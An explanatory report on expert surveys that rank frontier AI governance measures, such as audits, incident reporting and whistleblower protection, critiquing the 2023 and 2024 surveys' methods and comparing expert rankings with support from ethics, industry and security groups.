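# Expert rankings of frontier AI governance measures, and how they compare with measures that have broad support

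## What the rankings rank, and whose support counts

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules, standards and company practices that governments and developers use to try to limit harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Part of the field deals with extreme risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Since 2022, several research teams have asked experts about long lists of possible measures and used the answers to rank them. Civil rights organisations, AI companies and security specialists have also made their own demands, and some measures appear both in those demands and in the expert rankings.

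The rankings cover governance measures, meaning any practice, safeguard or legal rule intended to reduce risk from AI. In a third-party audit, for example, a body independent of the developer examines a model before release. A duty to report incidents requires a developer to tell a government or other developers about accidents, near misses and security breaches. Whistleblower protection shields employees who tell outsiders about a danger at their company. Any of these can be a company's voluntary practice or a law enforced by fines, and people who support the voluntary version may well oppose the law.

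### Four questions about one measure

An expert who calls audits "important" could mean that developers should commission them, that they would make a catastrophe much less likely, that they are feasible with existing auditors and legislators, or that they should receive additional funding or research time. An expert can hold any one of these views without the others.

The easiest question to ask experts is whether a measure should be adopted. In 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, asked 51 experts how strongly they agreed that AI developers should take each of fifty measures. The experts could support every measure without choosing between them. Judging risk reduction is harder, because experts have to estimate how much risk there would be with and without the measure. Feasibility combines two questions, whether engineers and officials could carry out the measure and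 whether politicians would let them.

A judgement about added effort depends on how much other people are already doing, which the other three judgements can ignore. The think tank Rethink Priorities came close to asking about added effort directly in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In late 2022, it asked 107 people how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals.

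Suppose a panel compares ten measures, one of which would require every frontier developer to staff a 24-hour emergency telephone line for government officials. The measure ranks first on adoption because nobody objects to it, and probably first on feasibility too. It ranks much lower on risk reduction, since a phone call helps only in the few emergencies that someone notices in time. It ranks last on the value of added effort because developers can easily afford the line and another million dollars would achieve nothing. If every developer already had such a line, the panel could still rank the measure first on adoption, even though further work on it would have no value.

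Real panels split in similar ways. For *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing* (2023), Robinson, Daoud and colleagues asked 22 specialists to rate the effectiveness and feasibility of 52 proposals for sharing data on cancer genes, then pick the top three priorities in each policy area. The panel rated proposals that relied on the US Congress as effective but not feasible. One member explained that "Congress is dysfunctional." A proposal that professional societies should develop data standards scored well on both measures, yet few panelists made it a priority. The researchers chose their top proposals by adding the effectiveness, feasibility and priority scores, and they acknowledge that the total hides such splits.

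*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 29 European AI experts that measured desirability and probability on separate scales. Of those who answered, 86 percent thought robust global AI governance by the end of the decade would be desirable, and 28 percent thought it likely. The researchers call this a desirability-probability gap. Probability is a rough stand-in for feasibility, though, since an expert may think a treaty workable and still expect governments not to sign it.

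The format of the question also changed the result. The same experts rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance as highly desirable, but citizen participation came last when they had to rank a list of priorities. Some found the ranking questions hard to answer because they thought several options were equally important, and the researchers dropped ranking from the second round. Experts are more comfortable answering rating questions, but these let them avoid choosing between options.

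### Agreement scores and the Delphi method

Researchers usually summarise answers about adoption in an agreement score. Respondents choose a point on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, which Schuett and colleagues coded from −2 to 2. The score is either the average answer or the share of respondents who agree, and the two can produce different rankings. If ten experts all "somewhat agree" with a measure, its average is 1.0 and its share is 100 percent. If nine experts strongly agree with another measure and one strongly disagrees, it has a higher average, 1.6, but a lower share, 90 percent.

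The wording of the statements matters at least as much. One of the fifty said that developers should take "adequate measures" against espionage, which an expert is unlikely to oppose. Agreement with such a statement shows that the topic belongs on the list, but not how much security the respondent would demand or what they would give up to get it.

A single questionnaire records what each expert thought at the time. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each, and may revise their own. The traditional aim is a group judgement that no loud or senior member has dominated. A variant, the Policy Delphi, aims to lay out the disagreements over a policy and the reasons behind them. Ojanen and colleagues used this variant and departed further from the traditional design than most. They gave their panel only general findings from the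 first round, did not ask anyone to revise an answer, and let new members join for the second. Their figures are therefore closer to the results of two linked surveys than to a judgement that a group has converged on.

The largest recent Delphi study in the field, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ranks risks rather than governance measures. It drew on 272 experts, who assessed 24 categories of risk over three rounds, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Its results don't show which measures should come first, because a grave risk may have no good remedy, and a modest one may have a remedy so cheap that it deserves priority.

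These studies define "consensus" statistically. Ojanen and colleagues declared high consensus whenever more than 80 percent of answers fell on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale. Their panel therefore reached high consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, with 82 percent of answers at "unlikely" or the neutral midpoint. Consensus also depends on who is on the panel. Four-fifths of the second-round panel disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 panelists came from industry. The researchers point out this skew, which shows why strong agreement among experts cannot be treated as broad political support.

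### The four backing groups

Four groups recur in arguments over AI rules: AI ethics and civil rights groups, the AI industry, security groups, and people focused on extreme risk. Their positions vary by measure, but their main worries are fairly easy to state.

Ethics and civil rights groups worry mainly about harm that AI already causes or worsens, such as biased decisions, surveillance, poor conditions for data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. People focused on extreme risk worry mainly about AI systems that humans cannot control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that both descriptions easily turn into stereotypes. They trace much of the disagreement to how likely each side thinks it is that developers will be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control. The extreme-risk side expects this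 to happen eventually, while the ethics side thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in their values. The extreme-risk side tends to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens now.

Arnold and Toner (2024) report in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that industry's standard complaint about safety regulation is that it will stifle innovation and let China take the lead. But the industry is divided. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes technology leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, the American campaign groups that may raise unlimited sums, while groups led by technology employees press for stronger oversight on far smaller budgets.

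"Security" covers two concerns. One is national security, meaning what rival states might do with AI or through it. In The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, the software founder Tim Estes describes a national security wing of President Trump's coalition that worries about Chinese influence in AI. The other is the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security engineers therefore ask for measures such as a record of every copy, or defences strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The two concerns often go together, but they can conflict. For example, a defence official may want the armed forces to adopt a new model quickly, while the engineer guarding it wants fewer people to have access.

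The groups overlap. Arnold and Toner observe that many people in the extreme-risk camp align with Washington's national security hawks, and a safety researcher at an AI company who fears human extinction belongs to two of the groups. Her enthusiasm for audits is therefore weak evidence that her employer would accept an audit law. Organisations' public statements are better evidence. For example, *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, compares technology companies with civil society by analysing their submissions to the White House in early 2025.

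### Asking, accepting and keeping quiet

A consensus measure is one that ethics, industry and security groups each ask for or publicly accept. The definition leaves out the extreme-risk group because the aim is to find out whether other groups support the measures that would most reduce extreme risk.

This is a stricter test than the one used in technical standard-setting. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, requires general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, but not unanimity. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) compares this definition with the practice of the Internet Engineering Task Force, where the dominant view in a working group generally prevails. A standards committee can treat silence as assent because the interested parties have joined the process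 and know what is being proposed. In AI policy, silence is not enough to show consensus, because a group may never have considered a measure, or no bill may yet have forced it to take a position.

Asking for a measure also differs from accepting it, and political scientists have terms for the difference. In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) divided those involved in building welfare states into protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda; consenters, who join later; and antagonists, who keep opposing it. He argued that other scholars had mistaken employers' consent to social insurance for wanting it. Employers might consent because they feared how voters would react if the reform failed, or in return for changes that brought the reform closer to their second-best preference. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, Korpi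 suggested looking at the order in which the parties entered the process.

The same check works for AI. A company that endorses an audit law only after a harsher bill has begun to advance is a consenter. Its acceptance still counts, because that is often enough to get a law passed, but it is poor evidence that the company would defend the law once the pressure eased. Such pressure can ease. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes "a total reversal" in the US federal stance on AI regulation.

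Groups can also support the same measure for unrelated reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when parties agree on a course of action without resolving their deeper disagreement. For example, someone worried about the next election and someone worried about society's ability to reason through a later crisis could both support rules against AI-driven disinformation. Such agreements can break down without warning when a new case exposes the underlying disagreement. Stix and Maas think it is worse to agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, and would prefer agreement on something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

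Even a concrete measure can lose supporters when it becomes a bill. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) remarks on writers who accept that catastrophic AI risk calls for targeted regulation but oppose the targeted legislation that has been proposed.

### Why the overlap matters

If the measures experts rank highest already have broad support, people who work on extreme risk can leave much of the advocacy to others and concentrate on what remains. Support from other groups reduces the value of extra work on a measure, though the measure is just as useful. If the top-ranked measures lack broad support, a wide coalition will tend to work on whatever all its members like, and the most valuable measures will go undone.

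There are good reasons to want the coalition anyway. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who united against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. They contrast this with nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 deprived researchers of a chance to shape policy together. Arnold and Toner list several measures that ethics and extreme-risk advocates could pursue jointly, including third-party audits, public tracking of incidents and clear liability for developers, but they concede that the list is not a comprehensive agenda. Joining a larger alliance also has drawbacks. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, expects that as AI becomes a bigger political issue, safety advocates may become marginal within their own coalition. A coalition that includes industry may also get only what industry will tolerate, and Tech Policy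 Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that a weak law that gives companies legitimacy can do as much harm as no law.

Broad support is not enough to get a measure passed either. Arnold and Toner thought both camps should want a public incident-tracking system with investigatory powers, but they still expected serious opposition to it. A measure that most groups favour can go years without passing, and until it passes there is a case for spending effort on it.

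## The 2023 survey of fifty practices for AI developers

The fifty-measure survey is the best-developed example of a ranking by agreement score. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report it in full in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They ran it from 26 April to 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The statements were about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added Microsoft and Meta because those two companies do similar research.

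### Who answered, and what they rated

The researchers chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and job roles, and also considered who was likely to take part. This is a purposive sample, meaning that the researchers picked people for what they knew instead of drawing names at random.

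Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 of them (55 percent) replied. They admit that their list probably favoured people they already knew. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), had a response rate of only 17 percent, with 524 answers from the 3,030 people emailed in 2019. The organisers chose some of those people because two large conferences had accepted their papers.

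Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society, though respondents could name more than one sector. Nobody reported working for a government. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named publicly. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their employer and one gave Anthropic. Many of the others worked at universities, think tanks or funders with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

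The fifty practices came from what companies already did, what they had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents had to rate thirty of them and could skip the other twenty. Between 36 and 39 people rated each of the optional ones. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per practice.

Respondents could answer on a scale from −2 to 2 or choose "I don't know". The researchers left the "I don't know" answers out of the averages but kept them in the percentages, so the percentages understate support for unfamiliar practices. For example, 57 percent of all respondents agreed that developers should adopt enterprise risk management, a framework for handling risk across a whole organisation, but a quarter chose "I don't know". Among those with an opinion, 76 percent agreed.

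The respondents also suggested fifty more practices. These included protecting whistleblowers, disclosing where training data comes from and the labour practices behind it, publishing environmental impacts, and setting up ways for affected communities to give feedback. Several of these are closer to the concerns of ethics and civil rights groups than most of the original fifty are. Nobody rated the added practices, so their absence from the ranking is not evidence that experts thought them unimportant.

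### What the experts agreed on

Average agreement across the fifty practices was 1.39, a little below halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. A majority agreed with every practice except notifying other developers before a release, which half of those with an opinion favoured.

Seven practices reached 98 percent, or 50 of 51 people:

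- assessing risks before deployment
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning third-party model audits
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- commissioning external red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses
- reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it

The first five also had the highest averages. They appear below with the five lowest.

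| Practice | Average | Strongly agree | Agree in total | Disagree in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 92% | 98% | 0% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 86% | 98% | 0% |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 84% | 98% | 2% |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.80 | 82% | 98% | 0% |
| External red teams | 1.76 | 82% | 98% | 2% |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 25% | 73% | 10% |
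| Notifying people a model will harm | 0.89 | 22% | 56% | 6% |
| Letting other developers' researchers examine models | 0.72 | 18% | 59% | 15% |
| Not deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | 22% | 57% | 16% |
| Notifying other developers before deployment | 0.44 | 11% | 42% | 13% |

Even the lowest-rated practices had positive average scores. The rule against large jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at only 16 percent.

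### Why the top of the list has no reliable order

The survey has a ceiling effect, meaning that so many answers are at the top of the scale that it can't separate strong support from even stronger support. The median answer was "strongly agree" for 33 of the fifty practices, and 47 of 51 people strongly agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. Someone who strongly agreed with both these assessments and red teaming would give them the same answer, even if they thought the assessments were ten times as valuable.

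The order of the top-ranked practices depends mostly on a few skeptical respondents. One strongly disagreed with external red teams, which came fifth. If that person had chosen the neutral midpoint, red teaming would have tied with audits and safety restrictions at a mean score of 1.80.

The percentages don't separate the highest-ranked practices any better. Suppose the 51 respondents were a random sample from a much larger population of similar experts, and let *p* be the share of that population who agree with a practice. In samples of *n* people, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). One common 95 percent interval, the Wilson interval, includes every value of *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share.

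For each of the seven leading practices, 50 of 51 respondents agreed, a share of 0.980, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 90 to 99.7 percent. The lower limit is 0.897 because, if true support were at that level, the standard error would be √(0.897 × 0.103/51), or about 0.043, and the observed share would be 1.96 standard errors above it. The upper limit comes from the same calculation. For the next practice, using state-of-the-art alignment techniques, 49 of 51 agreed, and the interval runs from about 87 to 99 percent, so the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

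The averages near the top of the list are also close together. First and fifth place are 0.14 apart. If we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from −0.06 to 0.34, which includes zero. The gap between first and last place is 1.46, with an interval from about 1.1 to 1.8. The survey therefore distinguishes the most popular practices from the least popular, but it doesn't show whether a legislator should start with audits or red teams. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the findings "to prioritize different policy interventions", but the results don't support prioritizing among the practices near the top.

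These intervals account only for chance, and the respondents were not a random sample. Missing replies are a smaller concern for the leading practices, because even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed one of them, 50 of the 92 invited experts, or 54 percent, would still have supported it. This calculation doesn't account for people the researchers never invited.

### Advance notice to governments

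Two of the lower-scoring practices would give governments a role before a model reaches the public. Notifying "appropriate state actors" before deployment averaged 0.90 and came 46th. Registering large training runs with a state actor averaged 1.06 and came 43rd. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify which state actor would be appropriate, and they suspect that respondents were unsure.

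That can only be part of the explanation. The statement on incident reporting also referred to "appropriate state actors", yet it averaged 1.72 and ranked tenth. The experts apparently had little objection to telling a government about an accident or near miss. They were less supportive of telling it beforehand, and advance notice to affected people and to rival developers scored lower still. Advance notice may have been less popular because it can give the recipient a chance to object or intervene, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

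The averages also differed by sector:

| Practice | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Registering large training runs | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Pausing training if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Giving independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
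| Letting other developers' researchers examine models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Company staff were less supportive than the others of notifying the government and of pausing, and more supportive of scrutiny by outside researchers and rival companies. Support for audits was nearly identical in all three sectors. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they are not good evidence that industry accepts scrutiny as long as the state isn't involved.

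The groups were small. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, because fifty tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce two or three false alarms on average. With this correction, even the clearest difference would need a p-value below 0.001. The gap on notifying governments might have passed an ordinary test if it had been the only one. The survey therefore leaves open whether the sectors disagree about these practices, and its finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence that they agree.

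### The higher scores from company staff

Schuett and colleagues found one significant difference between sectors. Average agreement across all fifty practices was 1.54 among company staff, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. They say this suggests that people closer to the technology support the practices more strongly.

Even if the gap is real, it could have other explanations. The researchers chose company staff with a record in AGI safety and governance, who may be more cautious than their colleagues. Some of the practices were already routine at these companies, which made them easy for staff to endorse. The respondents spoke only for themselves, so their answers are not evidence that industry accepts the practices.

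The statistics behind the gap also have problems. The researchers compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. The count can't exceed the number of pairs. Twenty-five company staff and 13 academics make 325 pairs, yet the paper reports a count of 325,295. The test must have treated each rating as a separate observation, as if one person's fifty answers had come from fifty people, which makes a small difference look far more certain than it is. The count for company staff and civil society, 1,106,715, is too large even on that basis, because there would be only 812,500 pairs if all 25 company staff and all 13 civil society respondents had rated every practice.

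The averages also conflict with the paper's appendix, which lists each sector's average for every practice. The mean of those fifty figures is 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so on these numbers company staff were no more supportive than academics. The appendix covers 11 academics instead of 13, which might explain part of the discrepancy in their score, but it includes all 25 company staff, whose average is still well below 1.54. The claim that insiders are the most supportive should carry little weight until someone reconciles the figures.

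### What agreement with an abstract statement is worth

In May 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

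The first evaluator's main concern was the sample. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator warns that safety-minded respondents may be over-represented, which would raise agreement with almost every item. The evaluator also worried about company affiliations, put at "over 40%" of respondents in an excerpt in the evaluation managers' forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025). The true share was 49 percent. The lower figure comes from a table in the paper that divides the 25 company staff by all 57 sector answers, including the second answers of people who named more than one sector.

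The second evaluator objected to the list of practices and wanted an explicit rule for which ones to include. If researchers take practices from companies and then ask company staff whether companies should follow them, agreement is unsurprising. This objection is weaker for items from the academic literature, but the paper doesn't show each item's source, so readers can't easily check how much difference this makes.

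Both evaluators questioned what agreement with such general statements means. The first pointed out that respondents never had to weigh a practice against its drawbacks, and asked whether they would still support audits or red teaming if these significantly delayed product releases. Drawbacks did come up at a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. The 21 participants discussed obstacles to best practices, none of which appeared in the survey statements. These included the lack of criteria for judging an audit, pressure to keep up with less careful rivals, antitrust law, and the danger that a company's record of known risks would be used against it in court.

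The scores suggest that wording mattered. The statement that developers should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" averaged 1.80, while statements about particular ways to limit a release scored lower. Releasing a model in stages averaged 1.33, and a rule against open-sourcing powerful models unless the developer can show that it is safe averaged 1.25. Offering access only through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the developer's own servers, scored lowest at 1.19, even though the statement asked developers only to "strongly consider" it. "Appropriate" restrictions, like "adequate measures" against espionage, are hard to oppose, whereas a particular strategy gives respondents something definite to object to. Schuett and colleagues offer a different explanation, that even the statements about particular strategies were too general, since the right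 way to release a model depends on the circumstances.

The statements also did not specify when developers should adopt a practice, so one respondent might have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before AGI. Two people could strongly agree that developers should pause training when "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear, even if one would pause now and the other expects no such capabilities for a decade.

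Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug" because broad support for an idea gives others a foundation for working out the details. This is a fair defence of using the survey to set an agenda, since there would have been little point in designing audits if experts had rejected them even in principle. It is a weaker defence of the claim that experts have reached a consensus on what developers should do, because most of the disagreement may be about details that the statements left out.

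One evaluator also challenged the paper's conclusion that its findings "suggest that AGI labs need to improve their risk management practices", saying they could not see how it followed from the results. The survey recorded what respondents thought developers should do, but showing that practices fall short also requires evidence of what developers actually do. In a separate search of public information, the researchers found no sign that the leading companies had a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

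### An opinion from the spring of 2023

Some of the most popular practices barely existed when the experts endorsed them. Schuett and colleagues found public evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teams, but only OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits. They found nothing public about emergency response plans or pre-training risk assessments. Many respondents were therefore judging practices without having seen what they cost or whether they worked. Legislators have since written several of these practices into law, and *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by another group of researchers, reports a different panel's views on some of the same items.

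*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports the views of 166 experts surveyed between August and October 2024 on thresholds that could determine when a system needs further risk assessment or safeguards. The 2023 statements left these thresholds undefined, using words such as "powerful" and "sufficiently dangerous".

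Audits have also changed in scope. The 2023 statement was only that developers should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices. In the 2023 survey, the nearest equivalent was an audit of a developer's governance structure, which averaged 1.34, well below the 1.80 for an audit of the model alone.

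## The 2024 survey of safeguards across four kinds of risk

While the experts in the 2023 survey said what AI developers should do, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked a new panel of 76 experts in August 2024 which measures would reduce risk. They published the results that November in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The panel judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce each of four kinds of risk, then chose the ten they thought would be most effective together. Three of the six researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and a fourth, Noemi Dreksler, had also worked on the 2023 survey.

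### The questions and the panel

"Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The researchers drew four kinds from the Act's preamble:

- disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, including by cyberattack
- damage to democratic processes, such as elections and public debate
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, together with other serious dangers to public health and safety ("weapons risks" below)
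- harmful bias and discrimination

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, which the survey used, also mentions models that escape human control or copy themselves, but the survey had no separate category for these. Weapons risks are the closest of the four categories to extreme risk. They include mass death but not a permanent loss of control over AI.

Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk, on a five-point scale. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". "Not feasible" meant that the science or engineering was too immature, not that the politics were too hard. No more than 9 percent gave that answer for any measure. The agreement scores are shares of all 76 respondents, including those who answered "I don't know".

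The researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This separates experts' opinions of a measure from their opinions of governments, but it also means that they rated each measure under ideal conditions.

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 people they had found through publications, recommendations and their professional networks, and 76 (25%) completed the survey. Of these, 29 were experts in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons risks and 8 in critical infrastructure.

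### The eight priority measures

The researchers recommended eight of the 27 measures. Two of these measures involve outsiders before a model is released. In a third-party audit, the auditors, who here could include governments, evaluate the model itself and get enough access to retrain it for testing. In an external assessment of testing, outside specialists check how well the developer ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities. A pre-deployment risk assessment examines similar issues, including foreseeable misuse, but the developer can do it alone.

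Whistleblower protection includes ending contracts that forbid departing staff from criticising the company. Risk-focused governance structures are bodies and posts inside the company, such as a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Intolerable risk thresholds are red lines that a regulator or standards body sets, and a developer must be ready to halt work immediately if a model crosses one. Input and output filtering means monitoring what users ask and what the model produces, for example to catch malware or the genome of a virus.

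The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed that each measure would reduce each risk. The last two columns rank the eight measures by their lowest and highest scores.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | Weapons risks | Bias | Rank by lowest | Rank by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 1= | 1 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 | 1= | 3 |
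| Whistleblower protection | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 3 | 8 |
| External assessment of testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 | 4 | 5 |
| Third-party audit | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 5 | 2 |
| Risk-focused governance | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 | 6 | 6 |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 | 7= | 7 |
| Input and output filtering | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 | 7= | 4 |

All eight measures scored highest on weapons risks, although incident reporting scored equally high on critical sectors. All except incident reporting scored lowest on democracy; its score on bias was slightly lower.

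The answers are more spread out than in the 2023 survey, where respondents agreed with nearly everything. Across all 27 measures, agreement ranged from 16 to 91 percent. The lowest figure was the share who thought that "unlearning" techniques, which try to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model, would protect democracy.

The cutoff for the top eight is not sharp. More than 40 percent of respondents included each of the eight in their best combination of ten, and more than half rated each as effective against every risk. But the paper's charts show that two other measures also meet both conditions. One is releasing powerful models in stages, and the other is devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety. Thirty-one respondents included each of these in their combination, compared with 32 for filtering, the least chosen of the eight.

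If 76 people each picked ten of the 27 measures at random, a typical measure would appear in 37 percent of the combinations, and chance could easily raise that to 48 percent. Audits (64 percent), incident reporting (55), whistleblower protection (54) and risk assessments (53) are clearly above 48 percent, and governance structures (49) are only just above it. Thresholds and external assessment (45 each) and filtering (42) are below it, so their shares could be due to chance.

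### Two ways to rank the same scores

Whistleblower protection ranks third when measures are ordered by their lowest score across the four kinds of risk, but last when they are ordered by their highest. Agreement that it works ranges only from 66 to 75 percent. Filtering rises from joint last to fourth with the same change. The two measures probably differ because an employee can report almost any kind of danger, while a filter helps only if the dangerous content is recognisable. Part of a viral genome, for example, is easier to recognise than a political message that will mislead voters.

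Ranking by lowest score suits a regulator who must address all four risks with one law, or who can't tell which will be the most serious. It favours measures that most experts expect to help with every risk. It isn't useful to someone with a single overriding concern. A person worried only about engineered pandemics, for example, has no reason to rank filtering lower for doing little to protect elections.

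The highest score is a better guide for that person, but only because the highest scores all happen to be for weapons risks. If filtering had scored highest on weapons and audits on bias, ranking by highest score would have compared scores for different risks. Here, ranking by highest score gives the ranking for weapons risks, and the other ranking is nearly the same as the one for risks to democracy.

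Some of the rankings depend on very few people. On weapons risks, 66 respondents agreed that audits would help, 65 agreed for risk assessments, 64 for filtering and 63 for external assessment, so the order of those four means little. Comparing one measure across different risks is more reliable, because the same people gave both answers. For example, 64 thought filtering would reduce weapons risks, but only 39 thought it would protect democracy.

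Neither ranking shows how much a measure would reduce a risk, since the scores only count the people who expect it to help. For example, whistleblower protection ranks last of the eight measures on weapons risks, although 39 respondents strongly agreed that it would be effective, more than for any other measure except incident reporting. Its total is low because 11 people chose the neutral midpoint and relatively few chose "somewhat agree". If the measures were ranked by strong agreement alone, it would come second and audits would fall from second to sixth.

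Requiring measures to be effective against all four risks also affected which ones made the list. Restricting a model's riskier capabilities, such as acting autonomously over long periods, scored 75 percent on weapons risks, the same as whistleblower protection. Advanced information security, which protects a model's weights from thieves, scored 66 percent. Neither has much to do with discrimination, and they scored 33 and 36 percent on bias. Respondents chose both almost as often as filtering, but neither made the list of eight. A list chosen this way favours general-purpose oversight over specialised defences, and groups with different worries are also most likely to agree on general-purpose oversight.

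### Reasons for the top three, and doubts about them

Respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments. Uuk and colleagues read them with help from the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looked for patterns and shortened summaries that the researchers then checked. The summaries use words such as "many" and "several" without counts, so they show the respondents' arguments more clearly than how many respondents shared them.

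Experts who favoured incident reporting compared it with reporting systems in aviation, which have a good record. They thought it especially useful for weapons risks and attacks on infrastructure. Several wanted prompt reports that included near misses, so that developers could act before anyone was hurt. Some said reporting would need clear procedures and incentives. One expert warned that the reports could overwhelm recipients with information.

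Experts who supported audits valued their independence, because an outsider may notice what the developer has missed or would prefer to overlook. Many wanted auditors to attack the model as well as inspect it. But experts doubted that anyone could yet do the job properly, since there were no standard methods for evaluating a model and auditors would have to be both expert and independent. Some respondents thought that audits alone would not be enough for complex or long-term risks, and others doubted that auditors could detect bias or a danger that develops slowly. Consistent with these doubts, 11 people somewhat disagreed that audits would be effective for risks to democracy, where harm may build up over years of use, and another eight were neutral.

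Most experts considered risk assessments good practice, particularly if specialists in the relevant danger took part. The main objection was that a company assessing its own model has a financial interest in releasing it. Several experts said the value of an assessment depends heavily on who carries it out. Others pointed out that nobody can assess a risk they have not foreseen. Assessments looked most feasible for weapons risks, although only 24 respondents commented on the feasibility of any measure.

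Much of this criticism concerns conditions that respondents were told to assume. An expert who doubts that competent auditors exist could still give audits the top rating, because respondents had to assume competent execution. This assumption probably raised the ratings of audits and risk assessments more than those of filtering, because an audit may be worthless if the auditor is not independent of the developer, whereas a developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request.

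Practice was still far from the assumption in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that no mechanism existed to confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence. They also said that many of their auditing proposals depend on, or benefit strongly from, other institutions, including whistleblower protection and clear liability for harm. If they are right, separate scores for audits and whistleblower protection understate what the two can do together.

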